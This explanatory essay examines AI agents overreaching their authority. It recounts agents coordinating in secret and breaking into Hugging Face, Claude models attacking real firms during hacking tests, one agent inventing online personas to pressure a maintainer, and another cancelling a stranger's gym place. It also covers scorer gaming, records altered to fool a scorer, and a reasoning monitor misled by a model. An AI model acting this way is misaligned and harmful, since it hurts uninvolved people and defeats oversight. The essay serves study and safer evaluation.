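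OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI meant to keep separate then found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. They went on to exploit flaws in that service to reach the internet. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, identified 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

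The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and took credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, but it had to rebuild the affected servers and replace credentials. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to say that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

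METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early reports had said they wanted to steal the test's answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

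OpenAI says a major cause was giving agents tasks with no safe way to give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that kept working on them for a very long time tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and that agents too readily adopted goals from other agents. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in.

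Missing safeguards made this worse. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what the board meant. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July.

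### Claude's three real targets

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic wrote in the prompts that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

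The most serious damage came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it assumed or argued that the company was part of the exercise.

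Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from the scanner to enter the company's database. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

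In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag and included false information about the models' surroundings, so it seemed reasonable for a model to treat a real company as part of the simulation.

Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. It had also tested whether the evidence justified Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

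The researchers then reran Mythos 5 from the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

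Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. Limits on scope would still have helped. Mythos 5 never stopped in reruns without a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When researchers inserted the reminder, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns, but it stopped in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

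The OpenAI and Anthropic cases look alike from the victims' side, but they differ in ways that call for different remedies.

| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Exploited unknown flaws to get out of a sealed environment | Used a connection left open by mistake |
| Number of agents | Hundreds, sharing discoveries and dividing the work | One at a time |
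| Concealment | Some altered records of their own actions to fool the scorer | Anthropic found none |
| Limits on scope in the prompt | OpenAI has not published its prompt | None |
| Discovery | Hugging Face caught an unknown intruder, which OpenAI later identified | Anthropic found the incidents in its own records |

Stronger walls might have stopped OpenAI's models. For Anthropic, an ordinary check that the connection was closed would probably have been enough.

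The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had a similar accident in the same month, after deliberately giving agents internet access during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people online and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

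### Making the tests safer

The usual reply is that developers should repair the tests and keep running them. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that every exercise has a solution, to seal the environment and try to break out of it before use, and to monitor each run live. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than say there is no access, which may turn out to be false. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. If its staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

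Without such tests, the models would be just as capable, but developers would know less about them before release. OpenAI expects models from many other companies, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and an attacker using those models would not instruct them to stay within a test exercise.

The accidents also exposed a gap in the tests. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no solution within its scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. But the organisations harmed in the accidents had never agreed to take part in a test. A drug company must get its volunteers' consent before testing a medicine on them, but an AI developer has no way to ask everyone its test could reach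 if it escaped. Developers therefore have good reason to treat containment as part of the test rather than as a separate precaution.

### Products that reassure their buyers

A safeguard can also do harm by persuading people that they are safe. Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, makes this complaint about companies that sell guardrails. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models.

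In the typical sale Schulhoff describes, a vendor runs an automated attack program against a customer's model and shows the head of security a list of alarming outputs. The vendor then offers a guardrail that it says will catch nearly all such attacks. But these programs can break almost any model, so the customer learns little about its own risk from the list. The vendor has usually tested the guardrail on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other systems, so the guardrail looks stronger than it is, as did the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

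Buying a guardrail does harm if the company then gives an assistant access to mail or customer records that it would otherwise have withheld. Schulhoff thinks most companies don't need a guardrail, because a chatbot without tools can't do much that its users couldn't do with another chatbot, and for an agent that can act, limiting its access is a better use of the money.

Some of Schulhoff's arguments are weaker than the essay's conclusion. Like Vassilev, Schulhoff cites the vast number of possible prompts, but that number doesn't show how hard it is to find one that a filter misses. The essay also says that guardrails did not deter people in live contests, but contestants come to break things, and a thief with easier targets may be deterred. Schulhoff, who sells security courses and testing, has retracted the essay's criticism of CaMeL. The essay doesn't measure how buyers behave, so its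 claim about overconfidence is plausible but unproven.

The developers' own accidents are better evidence. In early July, OpenAI's staff blocked a route the agents had used, rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Anthropic later ran its monitors on the records of its three main incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat them as simulated too.

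However, Anthropic found that other safeguards would have blocked the incidents. Fable 5's filters for hacking requests would have stopped all three, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two. Schulhoff's criticism is about attackers who study a guardrail and work around it, but these models weren't trying to get past any filter. A guardrail that a determined attacker can beat may still stop a reckless assistant, so a buyer needs to know whether the vendor tested for attackers, reckless assistants or both.

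### Who may use the strongest models

Developers can avoid some false positives by checking who the user is. Defenders can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Anthropic gives selected partners Mythos 5 without its safeguards against hacking, while the public gets Fable 5 with them. This helps users who already have access, but Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A company under attack over a weekend can't wait for someone to approve its application.

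Governments have restricted access too. Forlini writes that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a jailbreak of Fable's guardrails on hacking. It also initially asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its guardrails. Such restrictions affect a hospital's security team as much as a criminal.

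Sacks argues against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. This is persuasive where a freely available model is just as good, since the restriction inconveniences only those who obey it. Reading an attack log seems to have been such a task, because GLM-5.2 did it well. The argument is weaker for models that can find and combine unknown flaws in a company's systems. If the free models can't yet do this, restricting the strongest models gives defenders time to repair the flaws those models find.

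Delangue would rather give open models to everyone, so that defenders don't need anyone's permission to use them. But attackers can download them too, and a small firm may not have the hardware to run a large one. Hugging Face's more practical advice is that, before anything goes wrong, a company should choose and test a model it can run itself. Developers could likewise approve hospitals, utilities and software hosts for trusted access in advance.

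### Comparing the harm prevented with the harm done

The million requests from the base-rate example show what someone would need to measure. Suppose a filter faces *A* attacks and *H* honest requests, catches a share *c* of the attacks and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the honest requests. Some blocked attackers will succeed anyway, perhaps with another model. If *r* is their share, the filter does more good than harm when

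*A* × *c* × (1 − *r*) × (harm per attack) > *H* × *f* × (harm per wrongly blocked request)

A filter that stops 99 attacks and blocks 9,999 honest requests is worth using only if an attack does at least 101 times as much harm as a wrongful block, assuming that no blocked attackers succeed elsewhere (*r* = 0). If half of them do, the minimum rises to 202 times. Sacks in effect claims that *r* is close to 1, in which case even an excellent filter prevents almost no harm. A developer can test that claim by giving the blocked tasks to the best freely available models.

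To measure *f*, a developer could let a new filter mark real requests for a few weeks without blocking them, and have people check a sample of both marked and unmarked requests. The developer should report results separately for security staff, biologists and other specialists, because a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.1 per cent of all honest requests could still be blocking most of what a few hundred incident responders ask for. The harm from each block also varies, so the developer should find out whether people rephrased the request, lost an afternoon or gave up.

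The catch rate *c* means little unless the attackers in the test can adapt to the filter. Tests of security training should compare the same model before and after training, and should count unauthorised actions and missed warnings as well as successful attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails are an easy way to do this. Hacking tests should be judged by how many runs reached outsiders, what damage those runs did, and which dangerous abilities the tests revealed in time for someone to act on them. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 and AISI's ten in 122 are a start, but the rates aren't comparable, because AISI had deliberately opened its connection to the internet and Anthropic's search is known to have missed a case.

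The harm per attack is the hardest number to estimate, because a few attacks may do nearly all the damage. A filter on a bank's assistant might look useless from its records after three years of stopping only pranks, and then prevent a theft that would have cost more than all its false alarms.

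## Whether "only what it was asked" can be defined and built

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, a Melbourne man tired of competing for places in popular gym classes, told an AI agent to book them for him. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a user's accounts and takes instructions over WhatsApp. The agent booked the classes, but also removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back.

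There was no attacker, so whether this was a failure depends on what Bird's request covered.

### What Bird asked for

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the case on 10 August. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reproduces several of the agent's messages from that report. The agent first found that the gym's booking software accepted reservations months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", it wrote, adding that the cancellation had worked and Bird was now third.

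Bird told it to undo the change. But the software did check identities when someone made a reservation or joined a list, so the agent could not put another member back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the list, and nobody seems to have told them.

Reports disagree about what Bird had asked for by then. In the ABC passage that Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he asked "if it was possible" to move him up, and the agent reported the cancellation. Fox News points out that he never told it to remove anyone. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a request rather than a question, saying he "asked it to move him up". The Next Web, citing ABC, writes that the first cancellation came before he had asked for anything. The agent's message fits either order, since it could have run its test an hour earlier or just before it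 replied. Bird's April post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, says only that the agent could cancel other members' reservations. It mentions neither the question about the waiting list nor an actual cancellation.

The evidence comes from Bird alone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists just two reports, his post and ABC's. Bird works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He has since deleted the post, according to a BBC report that SigmaLive reprinted as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often agents do such things. It is still a good test for a definition, which should let us decide, for each version of the story, whether the agent did only what it was asked.

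Booking an open class in the ordinary way was clearly authorised. Booking months ahead is arguable, because Bird wanted classes that fill up fast, but the gym had set a limit on advance booking and he had not asked the agent to get round it. Looking for a way up the waiting list is also arguable, because the reports differ. Bird had not yet raised the subject according to The Next Web's order of events, but he had more or less ordered it according to Axios's wording. The security researcher Florian Roth argued on X that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature offered.

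None of these versions authorises the cancellation, because a member can ask to be first in a queue without asking the agent to remove anyone from it. The honest answer to Bird's request was that he would move up when somebody ahead of him dropped out.

### Why the words alone don't settle it

"Can you move me to the top?" is a yes-or-no question, but people often use such questions to make requests, as in "Can you pass the salt?" An assistant that took Bird literally would only have answered him, and the stranger would have kept their place. Taking him literally would not have helped with his first request, "Book me a class." It specifies a result but not how to get it, so a booking made through a security hole satisfies it as well as any other.

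"Only what it was asked" is also too narrow as a limit on what the agent may do. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports one expert's view that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. Read strictly, this would mean the agent went rogue if it opened the gym's timetable, because Bird never mentioned that either.

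Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier compare such agents to the genies of folklore in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026). They describe two ways a wish can go wrong. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who let King Midas turn everything he touched to gold, follows the words to a result the user never wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the user's phone number. A "golem" genie gets the user the right thing but does harm along the way. It might break into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight.

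Bird's agent behaved like a golem, though it achieved less than later accounts suggest. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that it got someone into a full class by cancelling other people's reservations. But according to the agent's own messages, Bird moved up one place and was still on the waiting list.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, linked the case to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. That term fits a Dionysus genie better than this case, because Bird wanted to move up the list and did, at the expense of someone Bird hadn't mentioned in the request.

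Raghavan and Schneier's proposed Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The standard is what a reasonable person would take the request to mean, so the test needs human judges. Testers would give the agent real tools in an isolated copy of a real system, plant tempting shortcuts, and include some tasks that nobody can do honestly. They would score the agent on its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also run the same model in several harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and limits what it may do) to find out which limits work.

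The essay gives no formula, so two teams that chose different judges or weights could rank the same agents differently. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter post, objects that the fault lies in giving so much unobserved authority to a program whose behaviour varies. It proposes measuring instead whether an agent asks before taking a step that expands its authority in a consequential way. Bird's agent reached that point when it found that it could act on other people's bookings. A tester could look for such moments in a log without guessing what Bird wanted. But the post admits that consequential decisions are difficult to tell from harmless ones, and a tester would need much the same judgement as Raghavan and Schneier's reasonable person to tell them apart.

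### Words, meaning and entitlement

If Bird had typed "Kick the first person off the list," the agent would have been doing exactly what he said and meant when it cancelled the stranger's place. The stranger would have been no better off. An assistant can therefore do what a user says and means, and still do something the user had no right to ask for.

| Step | Do the words cover it? | Did Bird mean it? | Was Bird entitled to ask for it? |
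|---|---|---|---|
| Book an open class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book months ahead | Yes, because it is a booking | Perhaps | Not without the gym's agreement |
| Find out whether he could move up | Yes, once he had asked | Yes | Yes, by reading the rules or asking the gym |
| Cancel the first person's place | No | No, by his account | No |

The assistant can read the user's words and ask what the user meant. It is harder to determine what the user is entitled to, because that depends on the gym's rules, the law and what the other members have agreed to. Asking Bird to approve the cancellation would not have been enough, since the place was not his to give up.

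The booking software was also a poor guide to what was permitted. Its API, the interface through which other programs use it, accepted the cancellation because somebody had forgotten to write a check. An agent that assumes it may do whatever the software accepts will mistake bugs like this one for permission.

Even lawyers cannot say exactly who is responsible. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Delaney's candidates for liability included the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system. Liability depends partly on what the user authorised, so a court would also have to interpret Bird's question about the waiting list.

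### What such an assistant would need

An assistant that meets all of these standards needs a model of the request's scope. For Bird's request, the scope might have been "his own bookings, through the functions the gym offers its members". Cancelling another member's reservation would then have been out of scope, even if the software accepted it.

Users can try to write down what an agent may do. In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, Graham Barlow suggests adding a line to every agent's instructions that restricts it to the options an ordinary user normally has, forbids it to alter another person's booking, and requires it to ask before any irreversible step. An agent that followed this line would have left the stranger alone. But it would also have to refuse to move a husband's booking when both spouses wanted that, and ask before sending any email, because nobody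 can reliably unsend one.

The assistant also needs to know what its actions do. Bird's agent called the cancellation a test, but on a live system, successfully testing whether someone's place can be cancelled actually cancels it. An agent that understood this would have seen that it could not find out whether the flaw worked on other members without risking harm to one of them.

A preference for reversible steps would have helped for a similar reason. The agent removed the stranger and only then told Bird that it couldn't restore them. It should have assumed the cancellation was permanent unless it had good reason to think otherwise, and looked for a way to answer Bird's question that left nothing to undo, such as reading the gym's rules. Reversible steps can still do harm. If the software had let the agent sign the stranger up again, they would have been at the back of the queue.

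An assistant can decide when to ask the user partly by comparing the expected value of asking with that of acting at once. Suppose a step is worth *V* to the user if they approve of it, they would object with probability *p*, an unwanted step does harm *L*, and answering a question is a burden of *c*. Acting at once is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* on average. Asking first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*, so the assistant should ask when *pL* is greater than *c*.

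Suppose a question takes half a minute. If the assistant is 98 per cent sure that a class suits the user, and a wrong booking takes five minutes to cancel, the expected loss from booking is a tenth of a minute, so it should book without asking. The assistant might be only half sure about the dentist's appointment in Monday's inbox, and finding a new appointment might take two hours. The expected loss is then an hour, so it should ask. In the waiting-list case, the stranger bears much of *L* and Bird cannot accept that loss for them, so the agent should have asked the gym or dropped the idea.

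Finally, the assistant must be able to stop and report failure. A good reply would have told Bird that he was fourth, that the gym offered no way to move up, and that the agent would let him know if a place came free. An agent whose training rewards only finished tasks has a reason to keep looking for another route. OpenAI's agents did this before the Hugging Face break-in, when they had no safe way to give up. Bird's agent could also have reported the security flaw without using it. It wrote the software company a good report only after removing the stranger, and because Bird told it to.

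### Penalties for side effects

Before language models could make bookings, researchers tried to build some of these abilities into machines, mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases but can't list everything else the robot might break, so the paper suggests a general penalty for changing the surroundings.

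A robot has to change something to do its job, and some things change on their own, so later proposals compared the result of each action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. Their penalty measures how much harder it is to reach other states of the world after an action than after doing nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with the vase intact unreachable, whereas moving a chair adds little to the penalty because the robot can move it back.

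Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), looked at goals instead of states. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue, and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them. A simple version of the adjusted reward is

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / *n*) × Σ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) |

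where *R* is the ordinary reward for action *a* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of extra goals. *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* from then on, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the formula uses the size of each change and ignores its direction, an agent also pays for gaining power it doesn't need.

Here are some made-up values for the gym.

| Extra goal | *Q* if the agent does nothing | *Q* if it cancels the stranger's place | Change |
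|---|---|---|---|
| Get Bird into the class | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Keep Bird's other bookings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Get the stranger into the class | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The value for getting Bird into the class stays the same because an agent that does nothing now could still cancel the stranger's place a moment later. Suppose moving Bird up one place earns a reward of 0.20, doing nothing earns zero, and λ is 1. If the extra goals include only Bird's, the penalty is zero and the agent cancels. With the stranger's goal included, the penalty is 0.70 / 3, or about 0.23. The adjusted reward is then about −0.03, so the agent leaves the list alone. But if the designer adds 17 more goals that the cancellation doesn't affect, the penalty falls to 0.70 / 20, or 0.035, and the agent cancels again.

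Randomly chosen goals worked well in Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, probably because such worlds contain few objects and many goals depend on the same ones. But in a booking system with thousands of members, a random goal would rarely concern the first person on a particular waiting list.

Relative reachability would do better here, provided that the agent's description of the world included the waiting list, because the agent could not restore the stranger's place. But if the software had let the agent restore it, the penalty would have been close to zero even if the agent never did, because the old state would have stayed within reach.

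*Be Considerate* (2022), by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, addresses this problem more directly by including the effect on other people's or agents' future prospects in the agent's reward. That would protect the stranger, but it would also discourage fair competition. When Bird takes the last open place in a class, another member loses the chance to book it, which may be as large a loss as the stranger's. To treat these cases differently, the agent needs more than a measure of lost options. It also needs the gym's rule that open places go to whoever books first, while a place in the queue belongs to the person who holds it.

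### How often agents overreach

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about queues, and most could explain why it is wrong to remove someone from one, but that does not guarantee they will act accordingly. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, cited a warning by the Chinese developer Moonshot that its latest model might show "excessive proactiveness". They wrote that no benchmark scored whether a system does what its user meant. This was already slightly out of date, because in May *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) had tested programming agents on 500 harmless tasks with marked boundaries, in about 7,500 runs. Several broader tests followed in the autumn.

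*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) bases its tasks on documented real cases. A contract for each task separates the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions outside the agent's authority. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across 24 configurations. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so in 17.9 per cent of runs when the action caused direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it didn't, so harmfulness seems to have reduced unauthorised actions only slightly. The rate was 23.5 per cent under ordinary pressures and 17.6 per cent under malicious injections.

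Bird's question about the waiting list had no legitimate solution. *ScopeBench* (2026) sets agents security exercises with the same problem: they can reach the goal, a secret string, only by crossing a limit the user has stated. Handing in the string therefore proves a violation, and agents did so in 4.4 to 32.2 per cent of runs, depending on the model. A second model checked the runs in which the agent handed in nothing and found 331 more violations. The estimated totals range from 13 to 66 per cent.

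These agents had been told the limit, so misunderstanding can't explain all their failures. An assistant may know the scope of a request and still go beyond it when nothing else works. Clearer instructions would help Bird's agent only if the agent gave more weight to following them than to reaching the goal.

Agents can complete most tasks without exceeding their authorisation. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 test cases across seven domains, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. At least one run succeeded without overreach on 86.18 per cent of the tasks. This does not show that any one agent does so reliably.

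*OverAct* (2026) uses a much stricter standard. It compares the tools an agent calls with the minimum that the user's literal words require, so an agent asked to "check my balance" fails if it uses a tool the request didn't need. The paper separates this literal scope from what a particular user would prefer, and does not claim that every extra call is unwelcome. Giving the agent a list of exactly the tools it needed greatly reduced the extra calls without lowering task completion. But somebody who already knew which tools the task needed had to write the list, so the result doesn't show how an assistant could work out the correct scope for itself.

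People overreach as well, but apparently less. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared penetration testers, who try to break into systems with the owner's permission, working with and without a language model. Of the 20 people with a model, 15 tried something outside the permitted scope, and four of them accounted for 87.1 per cent of the attempts. Excluding those four and their counterparts in the other group, 11 of 16 people with a model overreached, compared with 2 of 16 without one. The people with models also found more flaws and got further into the systems, which may have given them more chances to overreach.

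These rates don't estimate how often an assistant will overreach in someone's home, because the testers chose tempting tasks. The newest models may also overreach less. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to do what Bird's agent did. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 also suggest that it escapes set limits less often.

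### What it costs to ask

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, agents that consulted the user before finishing took unauthorised actions in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that didn't. Agents were not randomly assigned to consult the user, so the difference may arise because more careful models ask more often.

If asking caused the whole difference of 7.6 percentage points, it would prevent one unauthorised action in about every 13 runs. With one question per run, asking every time is worthwhile only if an unauthorised action is worse for the user, or someone else, than 13 interruptions. Removing a stranger from a waiting list probably meets that standard, but opening one calendar page too many does not. An assistant that could tell these cases apart would need to ask far fewer questions.

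Raghavan and Schneier would count constant questions against an agent, because it could otherwise get a perfect score by asking them and never doing the job. *The Genie Problem* is more favorable to questions. It describes a website project in which a model found the cause of each fault and proposed the smallest fix, which the paper's author then approved or rejected, hundreds of times in a month. That suits a programmer who is at the screen and wants to learn how the code works. But Bird wanted to get rid of a chore, and if his assistant had sent him hundreds of requests for approval, he might have started approving them unread.

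An assistant's questions also have to bring out what the user wants. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with simulated users whose travel plans were vague and who revealed their preferences gradually. Even the best models discovered fewer than 30 per cent of the preferences by asking. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20 per cent of the time. Those models are now well out of date. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models also struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. A model with this weakness will ask needless questions if its developer encourages it to ask, and miss necessary ones otherwise.

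To judge whether a question is worth asking, developers could record how long users take to answer it and how often the answer changes what the assistant does. A question that users answer "yes" 500 times in a row is probably a waste of time, unless a "no" could prevent something serious.

### What would show that an assistant has learned scope

A low rate of overreach would not show that an assistant understands the scope of a request, because it can achieve that rate by refusing anything unusual. A better test would give it the same request in two settings that differ only in what the user is entitled to. In the first, the gym lets members swap places and the first person on the list has offered theirs to Bird, while in the second, nobody has offered anything. An assistant that understands scope would make the swap in the first setting and leave the list alone in the second. One that has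 learned only caution would refuse in both, and one that has learned only persistence would move Bird up in both.

Testers would need many such pairs, drawn from kinds of work that the developer had not used to train the model, and also some tasks with no acceptable solution. The judges should include people in the stranger's position as well as the user's. Careful human assistants should do the same tasks with the same information, to show how many mistakes and questions are reasonable.

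If a model matched those people on completed tasks, overreach and needless questions, and samples of its ordinary use showed the same behaviour, that would be strong evidence that scope can be learned. It would be evidence against this if successive models improved at everything else but kept overreaching in each new setting until someone wrote down the rules for that setting. Developers would then have to rely on people to write the limits and on software to enforce them. The judges will sometimes disagree. If half of them think Bird would want classes booked months ahead and half do not, the assistant has no right answer to learn and should ask him.

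## What discovered flaws and passed tests show about reliability

Suppose testers give two assistants 300 requests like Bird's question about the waiting list. The first never oversteps, and the second does so once. These results don't show that the first is safe or that the second is unsafe. The second assistant's mistake proves that it can overstep, but its long-run failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 6,000 to one in 60. The first could even be the worse of the two, because an assistant that oversteps once in every 100 requests still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a mistake.

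### How many clean trials a claim needs

If an assistant fails each trial independently with probability *p*, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An assistant with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of tests of *n* trials.

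Testers need three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. If some trials fail, they need more trials.

| Failures seen in *n* trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10.5 million |

A vendor that reports one failure in five million trials has much better evidence of reliability than a vendor that reports none in a thousand.

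Long tasks need very low error rates. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks without an error, it could make only about one error per 100,000 steps, and testers would need to observe some 300,000 steps without an error to show that.

The risk from repeated attacks adds up in the same way. Trade reports say GPT-6 Sol stops 97.13 per cent of attacks, though that figure is doubtful. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, a defence would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attacks.

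### Trials that are not independent

These calculations can be far off when the trials depend on one another. Suppose the defence always stops 97.13 per cent of possible attacks and never stops the rest. An attacker who picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times has a 2.87 per cent chance of success. With 100 different attacks the chance is 95 per cent again, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

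An agent may complete more than 37 per cent of long tasks, because errors often cluster in a few difficult ones, leaving more of the others error-free, and because the agent may notice and correct its errors. But if testers measured the 99.9 per cent on short tasks, and the agent becomes less accurate as its history grows, it will complete fewer.

A test also provides less evidence than its number of trials suggests when those trials are not independent. Three million trials made by rewording 1,000 requests may reveal little more than 1,000 independent trials would. With no failures, 1,000 trials support only an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the failure rate.

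Incident counts have a different problem, because often nobody knows how many chances for failure there were. Anthropic's models broke into real systems six times in 141,006 reviewed runs, or about once in 23,500, but they could do so only in runs with an open connection. If only 600 runs had offered that chance, the rate among them would have been one in 100. Reported incidents can also rise while the rate falls. If incidents double in a year when use triples, the rate falls by a third.

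In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use incident reports to classify causes, but do not calculate rates from reports that omit how much the system was used. They want developers to publish that figure, for example in task-hours or tool calls.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this standard still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

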